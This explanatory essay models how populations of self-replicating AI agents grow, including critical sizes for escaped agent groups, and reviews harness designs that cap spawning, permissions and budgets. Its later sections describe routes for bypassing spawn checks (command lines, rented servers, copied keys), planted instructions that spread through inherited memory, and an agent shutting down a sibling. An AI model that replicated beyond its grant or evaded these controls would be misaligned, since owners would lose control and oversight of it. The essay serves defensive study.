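A hundred unrequested copies will still be a hundred next week if none of them reproduces, but could grow to millions if each makes two more and those copies do the same. The standard mathematical model of such a population is the *branching process*, in which each agent makes a random number of replicas, independently of the others and with the same odds in every generation. Francis Galton studied the idea in the nineteenth century to explain why aristocratic surnames disappear, and scientists have since applied it to bacteria, epidemics and the neutrons in a reactor.

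The model depends on the reproduction number, *m*, which is the average number of working replicas an agent makes. The best success rate that Palisade Research measured for self-copying was about one in three attempts. At that rate, *m* is above 1 for any agent that gets more than three attempts before somebody removes it.

### Below one and above one

One founder has on average m children, m² grandchildren, m³ great-grandchildren and so on. If m is below 1, these numbers shrink towards zero and the lineage is certain to die out. Its average total size, counting the founder, is T. The founder has on average m children, and each starts a lineage of average size T, so T = 1 + mT, which gives T = 1/(1 − m). The average total is 10 agents when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99, so when m is close to 1, a small error in measuring it makes a large difference to the forecast.

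Lineages also vary widely in size around the average. If the number of children per agent follows a Poisson distribution with m = 0.9, 41 percent of founders have no children, while about one lineage in 60 grows to more than 100 agents. For this reason, *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026), a mathematical study of agents that start other agents, warns that an expected size can't replace a limit enforced on every actual lineage.

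When agents have exactly one child on average, the lineage still dies out, but its average total size is infinite. The one exception is a population in which every agent always has exactly one child, so the lineage never dies out. This is a known bug. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing an agent's context, warns that an agent may hand its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt, which does the same, and so on forever without any of them doing the work.

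Above 1 the lineage may grow without limit, though it may also die out early through bad luck. Suppose each agent makes two children with probability 0.6 and otherwise none, so that m is 1.2. Let q be the probability that the lineage dies out. Either the founder has no children, or it has two and both of their lineages die out:

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller is the probability that the lineage eventually dies out. The chance of dying out by the first generation is 0.4, by the second 0.496 and by the third about 0.548, and it rises towards a limit of 2/3. Two out of three such lineages die out by themselves, so an observer who sees one or two do so learns very little about m. With ten separate founders, the chance that all ten lineages die out is under 2 percent.

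An owner might try to keep m below 1 by refusing most requests for children. If each agent makes b requests and an approver grants each with probability p, then m = bp, so p has to stay below 1/b. *Reachability, Not Observation* simulated this with eight requests per agent and counted a population as escaped when it reached 100,000. No populations escaped at an approval rate of 11 percent, but 21 percent of them escaped at a rate of 14 percent. When m was 3, the populations that escaped took a median of 11 generations. This control is weak because the agents determine b. If they respond to refusals by asking twice as often, an 11 percent approval rate gives an m of 1.8.

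The same arithmetic applies to permissions. Wang separates agents that only think inside a sandbox from agents with authority to take irreversible actions, and calculates a reproduction number for the second group only. An agent with authority can start three sandboxed helpers, and the chain of authority will still die out if on average fewer than one of the three receives authority too. Suppose each agent with authority has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in the tree is 1.2 percent at a reproduction number of 0.6, 9.7 percent at 1 and 52 percent at 1.4. Making each agent 500 times less likely to cause a disaster cuts the first figure to 0.0025 percent but the last only to 51 percent, because in a lineage that never ends, even a very unlikely accident eventually happens. The calculation assumes that nothing else ever stops the tree, which is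 a good reason to add another way of stopping it.

### Limits that hold whatever m is

A hard limit makes the total finite even if m is unknown, but some limits that sound hard do not. In the table, b is the most children each agent may have, d is the number of generations after the founder, B is a budget, and c is the least of that budget that any agent uses.

| Limit | Largest number of agents ever started | Example |
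|---|---|---|
| Generations only | No limit | One founder can have any number of children |
| Children per agent only | No limit | Two each, forever |
| Both | 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ | 20 children each for three generations: 8,421 |
| Number running at once | No limit | 20 at a time, five minutes each: 5,760 a day |
| Budget divided among children | B/c | $100 at 50 cents or more each: 200 |
| Budget copied to each child | No limit | Every child may spend another $100 |
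| One count for the whole lineage | The count | 4,096 |

Limits on depth and on children per agent keep the population finite only when used together, and the total can still be large. If each agent has 20 children and there are three generations after the first agent, the total is 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 agents, with 95 percent in the last generation. Removing one generation reduces the total to 421, while halving the number of children to ten reduces it to 1,111.

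A cap on how many agents run at once, such as Claude Code's twenty, limits the load on the computers but not the total number of agents. If each agent lasts five minutes, a cap of twenty allows 240 agents an hour for as long as the session stays open. A cap of this kind limits the total only if the session has a closing time and each agent has a minimum running time or cost.

A budget keeps the population finite if each parent funds its children from its own budget. Suppose the founder has $100 and every agent costs at least 50 cents. Each parent pays its own cost and divides some or all of the remainder among its children, who do the same. No step creates money, so the agents can never spend more than $100 in total or number more than 200. This limit holds whether the agents form one long chain or the founder has 199 children. Wang proves the same result for a budget of risk, in which each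 dangerous action uses up part of a total allowance for the probability of disaster.

The minimum cost guarantees that the chain ends. If a child could run on half its parent's budget, however small, the budgets would go $100, $50, $25 and so on without ever reaching zero. The rule that *LCM* uses against endless delegation has the same weakness. A sub-agent that wants to start another must state which part of its task it is handing over and which part it will keep, so the task shrinks at every step. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation and concludes that no fixed depth limit is needed. That conclusion holds if the task has a smallest piece, such as a file. If each agent must keep at least one of 1,000 files, there can be at most 1,000 agents. But a task like "improve the report" has no smallest piece, so an agent can always describe a slightly smaller version of it.

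Copying a budget to each child removes the limit, just as copying an allowance of births does. If every agent's settings file permits $100 of spending and each agent has two children, the first agent and ten generations of descendants may spend $204,700 in total. Spending stays within $100 only if all the agents draw on one account that contains $100 and that none of them can refill. In that case, the account sets the limit and the settings file is unnecessary. The proof for a divided budget also fails if agents earn income, because it assumes that no money comes in.

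All these formulas assume that the rules of reproduction stay the same. Cadotte shows that alternating between two rules can make a population grow even if either rule alone would drive it extinct. For example, a population might consist of planners and workers that each live for one generation. Under one rule, planners make two workers each and workers make nothing. Under the other, workers make two planners each and planners make nothing. A lineage that starts with a planner dies out within two generations under either rule, but doubles every generation if an operator switches between them at the right moments. A budget or count for the whole lineage would still work despite the switching, provided the operator doesn't reset it each time.

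### When a limit sometimes fails

So far, every copy has kept its limit. Suppose instead that each copy has a 0.001 probability of losing it, perhaps because a settings file didn't transfer. If failures are independent, the probability that 1,000 copies all keep their limits is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one loses its limit is about 63 percent. That chance is 10 percent for a lineage of 105 agents and 99.98 percent for the full tree of 8,421. Reducing it below 1 percent for 1,000 copies would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per copy.

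The harm from one failure depends on the m of the agents that have lost the limit. If monitors remove these agents quickly enough to hold m at 0.9, each failure leads to ten unpermitted agents on average. The 1,000 copies produce one failure on average, so the expected total is also ten. If m is instead 1.2, with the same odds of two children or none as before, each failure has a one-in-three chance of starting a lineage that never dies out. The 1,000 copies then have about a 28 percent chance of starting at least one such lineage.

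Cadotte's equations extend this to a permitted population that keeps running. If 1,000 permitted agents produce one escape per generation and the escaped agents have an m of 0.9, the number at large settles at about ten unless the permitted population grows. The expected total number of agents ever at large is finite only if the expected number of escapes is finite. A lifetime cap on the permitted lineage keeps the number of escapes finite, so it also limits how many agents will ever be at large, even though those agents no longer obey the cap.

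Before it dies out, an escaped lineage with m below 1 could also change into one that grows. Epidemiologists have studied this for animal diseases that spread poorly among people. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, explain that anything that lets such a disease circulate longer gives it more chances to adapt. Breban and Schneider (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, approximate the risk as the chance of the crucial mutation times the chance that the new strain survives, divided by 1 − m. With a mutation chance of 0.001 and a survival chance of one half, the risk is 0.1 percent at an m of 0.5 and 0.5 percent at 0.9. At 0.99 the approximation breaks down, and their full equation gives 1.8 percent. Agents don't mutate as viruses do, but the division by 1 − m comes from the length of the doomed lineage, which depends on m in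 the same way for both. Monitors who get m just under 1 can therefore reduce the risk further by lowering m more.

#### Failures that come together

The 63 percent figure is for copies that fail independently, as they might if each transfer had its own small chance of going wrong. But copies of one agent have a lot in common, and a flaw in their shared harness would affect all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 copies lose their limits and a 99.9 percent chance that none does. The average number of failures is still one. The chance of any failure has fallen from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, but a failure now means 1,000 unlimited agents at once, which may be far more than the monitors can remove. Neither adding copies nor making each copy more reliable in other respects changes the probability of such a failure. In Wang's model, the risk for the whole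 tree can never be lower than the probability of the shared defect.

Engineers call these common-cause failures, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as several components failing from a shared root cause. They are especially damaging to layered defences. Two checks that each miss one bad copy in 100 will together let through one in 10,000 if they are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same copies.

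Having different people or models build the checks helps less than one might hope. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without talking to one another. The programs did not fail independently, and neither do programs written by coding models. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as one would expect if the programs failed independently.

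The overlap is larger still among copies of a single model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such copies were wrong about the same questions. The correlation between their errors, r, was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means always wrong together. At that correlation, N copies are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, which is about 1.4 for ten copies and also for a thousand. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. These were mostly small models choosing between two answers to questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to agents that police other agents. But an owner who has ten copies of a model vote on whether an eleventh may reproduce probably gets little more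 than one independent opinion.

### When agents help one another

In a branching process, an agent's chances of surviving and reproducing don't depend on how many other agents there are. This assumption fails when agents work together. In their theoretical paper *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) argue that collaboration can create a critical population size, below which a group of rogue agents shrinks and above which it multiplies without limit, even though the individual agents are no more capable.

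Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in poisoned water survived longer in a group than alone. Some species need a minimum number of members to hunt, find mates or defend themselves, and die out below that number.

The model counts active systems that can help to add further ones. An agent and its internal sub-agents count as one if they act as a single system. New members can be fresh copies or existing agents that the group recruits, so growth here is wider than self-reproduction. In each period, all N members make one joint attempt to gain access to more computers, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new members for each existing one, and whatever happens the group loses a fraction μ of its members to shutdowns, expired accounts and the like. On average, then:

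change in N per period = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

The group grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. This is the same as a reproduction number above 1, since a member lasts 1/μ periods on average and its reproduction number is κp(N)/μ. If the agents work separately, p is the same at every N, so there is no critical size and whether the group grows depends on how good each agent is.

For agents that collaborate, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. More agents can explore more branches, but each further level of depth multiplies the work. They assume that each extra level resolves a constant share of the cases still unsolved. Together these assumptions imply that doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2 to the power −β, where β measures the gain from collaboration. If a test with N₀ agents found a success rate of p₀, the critical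 size is:

N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In the paper's worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 percent. The group needs 20 percent to replace its losses, so the laboratory sees it shrink. With a β of 0.035, each doubling of the group's size cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent. Even so, the success rate reaches 20 percent at about 463 agents, and a larger group would grow.

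The number 463 is an illustration, and the formula is extremely sensitive to its inputs because 1/β is a large exponent. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With everything else in the example unchanged, that range gives a critical size of about 90 to 1,800. Each fit uses three data points from a task that doesn't involve adding agents, and Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a consistency check. They call the model a toy theory and don't claim that any present population is near a threshold.

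The model favours takeoff by assuming that there is no shortage of computers to take over, that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one, and that the work of all members adds up. Crawley and Tanaka try less favourable versions of the last assumption. If communication becomes a bottleneck, the critical size in the example rises to about 550. In that version, if β is below about 0.026, every group declines, whatever its size. If crowding makes large groups less effective, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 members.

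The most important assumption is probably that each success adds members in proportion to the size of the group. This fits a discovery that every agent can use, such as a flaw in software that runs on millions of machines, but not a break-in that yields one server with room for ten agents. If each success added a fixed number instead, losses would eventually overtake gains as the group grew, and the population would level off.

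The equation also tracks averages, which can mislead when the whole group succeeds or fails together. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the threshold is 20 percent, as in the example. A group exactly at the threshold succeeds in one period out of five on average, multiplying by 1.8 when it succeeds and by 0.8 when it fails. After one success and four failures, it has 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 74 percent, of its original members. A few lucky groups keep the average steady while most shrink, so a typical group would need to be larger than the formula says.

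In the model, a small group of escaped agents tends to shrink if it is below the critical size and somebody keeps removing its members. Faster removal raises the critical size. If losses in the example rise so that the group needs a 25 percent success rate instead of 20, the critical size goes from 463 to about 2,900, and at 40 percent it is 1.7 million. Cutting communication should also help, since splitting 600 agents into ten groups of 60 that can't reach one another leaves each group well below the critical size. But if a single agent is capable enough to replace itself, there is no safe size, and one escaped agent can start a growing population.

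Small groups that would die out alone can also grow if they meet. In an example of Cadotte's, two lineages each shrink by a quarter per generation when alone, but each reproduces faster the more of the other there is, as it might if one could obtain passwords and the other computing power. After 15 generations, a lineage on its own shrinks to about 1 percent of its starting size, while the two together grow 64-fold. If both start at a quarter of that starting size or less, they die out even together. Monitors who judge each lineage separately would expect extinction in both cases.

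Crawley and Tanaka conclude that laboratories should enlarge their agent populations gradually, measure how success at gaining resources changes with group size, and estimate the threshold again for each new AI model. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16. A test of 16 agents provides little evidence about 10,000, whether or not the numbers in Crawley and Tanaka's model are right.

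## Passing on permissions and budgets without enlarging them

Nobody yet knows at what size a group of cooperating agents would begin to grow by itself. An owner doesn't need to know this if a parent can give each child only some of its own permissions and part of its own budget, and software that the agents can't alter checks the transfer. The lineage as a whole can then never have more permissions or budget than its founder had.

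The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1966 the computer scientists Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that a program must hold to use a resource such as a file. Later systems let a program pass on a weaker version of a capability it holds, but never a stronger one.

### One request for one child

Suppose an agent is writing a report. Its owner gave it $10 and permission to read the project folder, write to the report folder inside it, use a library catalogue and a news archive on the web, and start child agents. It has spent $2 and lent $4 to a child that is still working, so it has $4 left. It is about to start a second child to check the report's references.

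1. The parent's model writes a request. The child should be able to read the report folder, write to a subfolder for notes, use the library catalogue, spend up to $3 and run for an hour. It should not be able to start children of its own. So far this is only text, and nothing has started.
2. The harness identifies the parent from the session that sent the request and looks up the parent's grant in its own records. It ignores anything the request says about the parent's permissions, because a model can write anything, including text that a malicious web page has talked it into writing.
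3. The harness compares the two lists item by item. The notes folder is inside a folder the parent may write to, the catalogue is one of the parent's two sites, and the parent may start children. If the request had also included email, which the parent doesn't have, it would fail here.
4. The harness checks that the parent has $3 to lend and subtracts it in the same step. If it checked first and subtracted later, two $3 requests arriving together could both pass against the same $4.
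5. The harness records the child under its parent's name, with its grant, its loan and its end time.
6. The harness starts the child with only the tools that its grant covers.

The child finishes after spending $2.20, and the harness returns the other 80 cents to the parent.

| | Spent | On loan to running children | Left for the parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | $2.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $10.00 |
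| After the loan | $2.00 | $7.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| After the child finishes | $4.20 | $4.00 | $1.80 | $10.00 |

If the child had been allowed to start children of its own, the harness would have checked their requests against the child's grant and its $3 budget, not against the founder's $10. The rule works the same way in every generation, as the inheritance test requires. It also depends entirely on records that agents can't edit. Otherwise, an agent with $4 left could raise its recorded balance instead of requesting more money.

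### L3M

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a harness from Amazon that makes these checks. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs about a program's code, so a change that breaks a proved property doesn't build.

L3M keeps each agent's grant and budget in Git, a tool for tracking changes to files, on a branch that the agent can't write to. A human writes the first grant. After that, agents can issue grants to their descendants but never to themselves.

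When an agent starts, the harness creates a *token* for each permission in its grant. A file token lists the folders the agent may use, and a network token lists the sites it may reach. Every operation on files, the network or other programs needs the matching token as an input, and the harness gives the model only the tools its tokens cover. A hostile web page can change which actions the model attempts, but it can't give the model a token.

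A request for a child goes through much the same steps as in the example. The harness rejects a request that exceeds what the parent has, rather than trimming it to fit. The right to start children is also part of the grant and has three levels. An agent may have no such right, may start only children that end when the call that started them returns, or may start children that continue afterwards. The middle level suits an owner who wants an agent to use helpers but not to leave anything running.

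L3M measures budgets in model calls, which the paper calls "fuel". At an average of 5 cents a call, the $10 in the example would cover 200 calls. Every active agent uses at least one call, so the lineage can't have more than 200 active members over its lifetime. Fuel limits spending less reliably, because calls vary in size. In the paper's tests, L3M with a command line and Claude Code each needed about 53 model calls per successful attempt, but L3M used 7.7 million tokens and Claude Code used 4.4 million.

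L3M also lets agents write new tools. For example, an agent can write a short program to collect every "to do" comment in a large folder instead of reading the files one by one. In an ordinary harness, such a program might do things the agent itself isn't allowed to do. L3M requires each program to declare which parts of the outside world it uses, does not load a program that uses anything else, and gives it only tokens that the agent already holds. These programs can also start child agents, but only through the same check as before.

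When an agent's work is done, L3M can *retire* it by deleting its grant, after which nothing can run under its name. Retiring an agent also retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest. Unspent fuel goes back up the tree, and the record of what each agent did remains.

#### What the proofs cover

The best-supported claims are about permissions at birth. Lean's checker has verified that a new child's grant never exceeds its parent's. It has also verified that every descendant's grant stays within the founder's, after an adjustment for each agent's own branches and mailbox. An agent's children may use some of these, although the founder's grant never listed them. Eisenach and colleagues give a counterexample showing that without the adjustment, the claim about descendants is false after a single generation.

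Grants can also change after an agent has started, and here the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the founder in the example starts an editor with no web access, and the editor starts a proofreader, also without web access. The founder can later give the proofreader access to the library catalogue, because the harness compares a new grant with the issuing agent's own grant, not with that of the recipient's parent. The proofreader then has access that the editor lacks, and since L3M agents can by default send mail to their descendants, the editor can ask it to look things up. The lineage as a whole still has no more permissions than its founder, but an owner who had kept the editor off the web to protect a private file would lose that protection. When a human issues a later grant, there is no issuer's limit to compare it with, and the theorem doesn't apply.

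The budget theorem shows that, for one batch of loans, the new loans plus what the parent has left can't exceed the parent's limit. Extending the proof to a whole run would need a further result about later loans, repayments and updates, according to the paper's appendix. The paper's summary of its guarantees, however, describes the theorem as a limit on everything a subtree can spend.

If a bug returned too many calls to a parent, its descendants could make any number of calls even though every loan satisfied the theorem. Suppose a parent lends 40 calls to a child that uses 30, and the bug returns all 40 instead of the remaining 10. The parent could then lend the same 40 again and again. Nothing suggests that L3M has such a bug, but the divided budget keeps a lineage finite, so a proof that repayments are correct is the most important one still missing.

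L3M also relies on tokens being impossible to forge. Whenever developers build the harness, a check rejects code that creates a token in the wrong place, but nobody has proved that it catches every case. For the tools that agents write, Lean has verified only that each component a program names directly is on the approved list. The claim that a malicious program can't escape rests on argument and testing. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim no theorem about the runtime as a whole.

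### Ceilings that only fall

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a design in which every tool call passes through a gateway outside the model. The gateway tracks the acting agent's place in the chain from the human down. A child receives only the permissions that are in both its parent's scope and its own role. If a request exceeds these, the gateway grants only the allowed part, whereas L3M would refuse the whole request. Trimming avoids a second request, but the child may discover halfway through its task that it lacks a permission it needs.

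The gateway also applies six ceilings, which can stay the same or fall from parent to child but never rise:

- the depth of delegation;
- the total potential damage, or "blast radius";
- the number of irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- the combining of actions across different domains;
- the cost of computing.

The damage ceiling bars an agent from touching any resource whose damage score is above it. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how many people or systems the resource affects, how hard the harm is to undo and how sensitive the data are. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88. By default, each child's ceiling is 70 percent of its parent's. If the founder starts at 1, its children can't touch the database, and its great-grandchildren, at 0.34, can't touch the team document either. Any damage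 allowance that a child's ancestors have used also counts against the child, so delegating a task doesn't reset the count.

Muruaga proves that an agent's reach never grows from one generation to the next, although no computer has checked the proof. The theorem covers a single line of descent, not the combined reach of siblings. Two children that each get 70 percent of their parent's ceiling have 140 percent of it between them, unless the gateway counts their use against one shared total. None of the six ceilings limits the number of children. The design is better at limiting the harm one hijacked agent can do than at limiting how many descendants an agent can have.

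Comparing each child's permissions with its parent's, item by item, can miss dangerous combinations. For example, a parent that may read confidential files and send email can give the first permission to one child and the second to another. Each child has fewer permissions than the parent, but together they can still leak the files. The gateway keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company.

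Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's tool call into an agent's work in four simulated settings. Attempts to send data out succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without the gateway, which blocked all of them when it was in place. It failed to stop an attack that read the data in one session and sent it in another, because the history starts afresh with each session. A child that outlives its parent's session would therefore have to inherit that session's history.

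### A human signature for every child

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) presents a protocol for agents that spend money. An isolated program holds the cryptographic keys that authorise payments and signs only the payments that the owner's policy allows. An agent can create a sub-agent only if the human owner signs a certificate that lists what the sub-agent may do, the most it may spend without asking and its expiry date. The sub-agent's abilities must be a subset of its parent's, and its spending limits come out of whatever the parent has left. The program also charges everything the sub-agent spends to the parent's budget, so the first agent and all its descendants together can't spend more than the first agent's budget. Chains can be at most five agents deep, and a parent can't approve its sub-agent's requests for exceptions.

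This design has the strictest permission rule of the three, because a named person must agree to every member of the lineage. It is also the hardest to use. The owner in the example would have to sign a certificate for a child that costs $2.20 and lasts less than an hour, and a coding agent may need twenty such helpers at once. People who receive many requests tend to stop reading them. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. At that rate, a signature shows that someone agreed but is weak evidence that they considered the request. It seems more sensible to require signatures only for children that will outlast their task or control real money, and to let the harness admit short-lived helpers under a grant that a person has set.

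AESP's policy enforcement also depends on the agent being unable to call the signing functions directly, as Wang acknowledges. The software exists and has 208 automated tests, but there are no results yet on how well it stops unauthorised transactions. The target is to block at least 90 percent of them while holding up no more than 5 percent of legitimate ones.

### Limits in ordinary tools

Most agents in use today run under much simpler rules. Claude Code's defaults of three layers and 20 running sub-agents were still in force on 12 November 2026, according to Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Users can change both numbers, and Anthropic documents several exceptions to the second:

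- A fork that the user starts takes up one of the 20 places, but the limit never blocks it.
- Resuming a finished sub-agent skips the check, so the number running can go above 20.
- The limit doesn't apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode.
- Agents belonging to other features, such as workflows and agent teams, have limits of their own.

Soldani writes that Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run.

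In Claude Code, a sub-agent can run with broader permissions than its developer set. A developer can put a reviewing sub-agent in a mode that only lets it plan, but if the main conversation is in a mode that approves edits automatically, Claude Code ignores the stricter setting and runs the sub-agent in that mode too. It also ignores a misspelled setting without reporting an error. Soldani advises developers to restrict a sub-agent through its list of tools instead, but a sub-agent with no editing tools can still change files if it has access to the command line.

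A permission can also pass from a sub-agent to its parent. When a user grants a background sub-agent's request for the rest of the session, the main conversation gets that permission too. A sub-agent can also have access its parent lacks, because its definition file can connect it to an outside tool server that the main conversation can't use. The tests in *Ring-0 by Default* found no sub-agent with more access than its parent, but they covered only file access. Anthropic presents the extra server as a way to keep long tool descriptions out of the main conversation, and the user must trust a project's folder before a definition stored there can add one. This is a reasonable convenience, but L3M would refuse a request to give a sub-agent access its parent lacks.

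OpenClaw has published more than one set of defaults. One prevents sub-agents from starting any of their own, while another lets them delegate down to a depth of five, with up to five active children each. Those two limits alone would allow 3,905 sub-agents to run at once, compared with five under the stricter default. An owner who relies on a default should check it after every update. Two research systems, Recursive Agent Harnesses and AgentSpawn, stop at a depth of three, as Claude Code does.

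Limits of this kind work well for ending runaway loops and protecting the computer from overload, but they don't make a lineage finite without a shared budget.

### The cost in usefulness

An agent that is allowed to do less will finish fewer tasks. Eisenach and colleagues measured this on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents working at the command line. They used Claude Opus 5 throughout and allowed three attempts at each task.

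| Set-up | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a command line | 27.0% |
| L3M without a command line or self-written tools | 24.3% |

In the version without a command line, the harness could undo each action or had limited that action's reach in advance. According to the paper, this version can do about two thirds of what L3M does with a command line. That is correct when counting tasks solved at least once, but successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. The larger drop matters more to an owner who needs a task to work the first time.

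The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret because it may have more than one cause. Eisenach and colleagues attribute it to L3M's untuned harness, and L3M's extra token use supports that explanation. L3M's command line also couldn't reach the network, while Claude Code's could, so this restriction may explain some of the gap.

Muruaga's gateway reduced task completion less. Across 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved those actions. The drop varied widely by type of task. When the gateway denied those actions, completion fell from 69 to 50 percent for banking tasks, but by only 4 points for travel bookings.

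Both studies measured the effect of restricting what agents may do, but neither compared a family of agents whose grants narrow with each generation with one whose grants don't, so the effect of the inheritance rule itself on performance is unknown. The rule probably hinders agents less when parents can predict what a child will need. If the reference checker finds that a source is in the news archive and not the library catalogue, it has to stop and report back to its parent, which has access to both and can start another child with the right permission. This takes one extra request, whereas an agent with no command line may be unable to finish.

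### Children made some other way

All these checks begin with a request to the harness, but an agent may be able to make a child without one. It can start a second harness itself if it has an unrestricted command line and a key to a model. It can also set up a copy on a rented server if it has a login for a hosting company, as the OpenClaw agent did when its owner asked. In either case, the harness receives no request that it could refuse, and it doesn't count the new child.

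This is a serious objection to any depth limit or child limit in a tool like Claude Code, where agents commonly have a command line. It has less force against L3M, which also controls the other routes. L3M's usual command-line tool runs in a sealed environment with no network, and by default a second model reviews every call to it. An unsealed version is available only with a special permission called "wild", and the paper states that its confinement argument doesn't apply to an agent with that permission.

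The spawn check therefore works only if the agent's other permissions don't let it get around the check. Permission to run any command, or to use an account that rents servers, is in practice permission to reproduce, even if the settings label it as something else. In the worked example, a hosting login would have let the agent bypass all six steps, and the rent would have been charged to the owner without coming out of the $10.

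Keys need particular care because they are easy to copy. Eisenach and colleagues point out that an agent able to read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish, and L3M can do nothing after that. It is safer for trusted software to use the key on the agent's behalf. L3M's harness makes the model calls itself, with credentials that can come only from the human's settings, and AESP's signing program never releases its private keys. A child that an agent made outside the harness would then start without a key and would need another way to reach a model.

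An owner can also set a second limit with the model's provider. The harness counts only the children it has recorded, but the provider counts every call made with the owner's key. If she had prepaid $10 and turned off automatic top-ups, an unrecorded child using her key could spend only what was left. The provider's count would also catch an error in the harness's bookkeeping, such as a loan repaid twice. It would not catch a child running an open-weight model on somebody else's computer. The harness can prevent that only by never giving the parent the tools to set up such a child.

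## What a child inherits and how copies change over generations

A child with a small grant can still misuse it if its parent passes on bad instructions. Suppose an agent writing a report starts a child to check the references. It puts its notes in the child's prompt, including the owner's rules on citation style, a list of sources it has already checked, a short script for searching the library catalogue, and a mistaken remark that the catalogue's dates are always right. The child inherits an instruction, a memory, a procedure and an error, all as text. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes the error from the rest, so the child will probably trust the dates, and so will any children it briefs.

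### How much memory to pass on

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model a group of agents as a family tree. A main agent is at the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each child has a role, a set of powers (such as starting or stopping other agents), the tools its role needs, a lifespan, and one of three kinds of memory:

- With full inheritance, the child starts with everything in its parent's memory, as a fork does in Claude Code.
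- With partial inheritance, it starts with a selection, roughly as an ordinary Claude Code sub-agent does.
- With no inheritance, it starts with none of its parent's memory.

Full inheritance saves the parent from having to write a briefing, but it is dangerous if somebody has planted an instruction in the parent's memory, for example through a web page that the parent read. Cai and colleagues prove that if every child gets a full copy of its parent's memory, an instruction planted in the main agent reaches every descendant that starts afterwards, because each agent that has the instruction passes it on to its children.

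Partial inheritance can stop the planted text at any parent that leaves it out of its children's briefings, but other parents may still pass it on. The text's own reproduction number is the number of children per agent times the chance that a child's briefing includes the text. If each agent has three children and half of all briefings include the text, that number is 1.5, and the text keeps spreading for as long as the tree grows.

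### Four failures in real harnesses

Cai and colleagues used the model to examine three open-source harnesses, mainly OpenClaw. They found four kinds of failure and demonstrated each on OpenClaw.

A child inherits most directly through unrestricted memory. OpenClaw can start children that do one job and report back, and children that hold a lasting conversation with a user. The conversational children received their parent's whole chat history and could use its logins as a fallback. In the test, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message included the word "popcorn", then had it start a child to tell jokes about history. The child followed the popcorn rule even though nobody had given it the rule.

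A second failure is the lack of resource control. By default, an OpenClaw sub-agent gets all its parent's tools except those for managing sessions, whatever its job. This passes the authority test for bounded reproduction, because the child has nothing its parent lacks. Cai and colleagues apply a stricter rule, that a child should have only what its role requires, so a sub-agent that tells jokes shouldn't have command-line access. They switched on command-line access for their tests, and in their demonstration a sub-agent followed instructions unrelated to its original prompt and set up a program to run whenever the user logged in.

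The child's memory also goes stale, because it is a snapshot from the moment the child started. If the owner later corrects the parent, or finds a planted instruction and deletes it, the child keeps using the old version. The demonstration tested a slightly different problem, which can affect any two programs that share a file. The main agent checked that a shared file contained "safe" and recorded this, while another agent changed the file, so the record was wrong by the time both had finished. This shows that OpenClaw doesn't coordinate its agents. The problem of late corrections matters more for inheritance, but it is inferred from the model and was not tested.

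The last failure is wrongful termination. Under the model's rule, only an agent's parent or the main agent may stop it. The researchers started two siblings, one to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and the other to update the price every ten seconds. When they told the first to shut down the second, it did. Losing a price tracker is trivial, but a hijacked child could shut down a sibling assigned to monitor it in the same way.

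Cai and colleagues found that the five other models they tried, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, were also susceptible. They conclude that the fault is in the harness and that changing the model brings no meaningful improvement. Their results make it unlikely that an owner could fix the problem just by switching models, but the paper gives no success rates. The sibling was killed because a model complied with the request, so a more cautious model might sometimes refuse.

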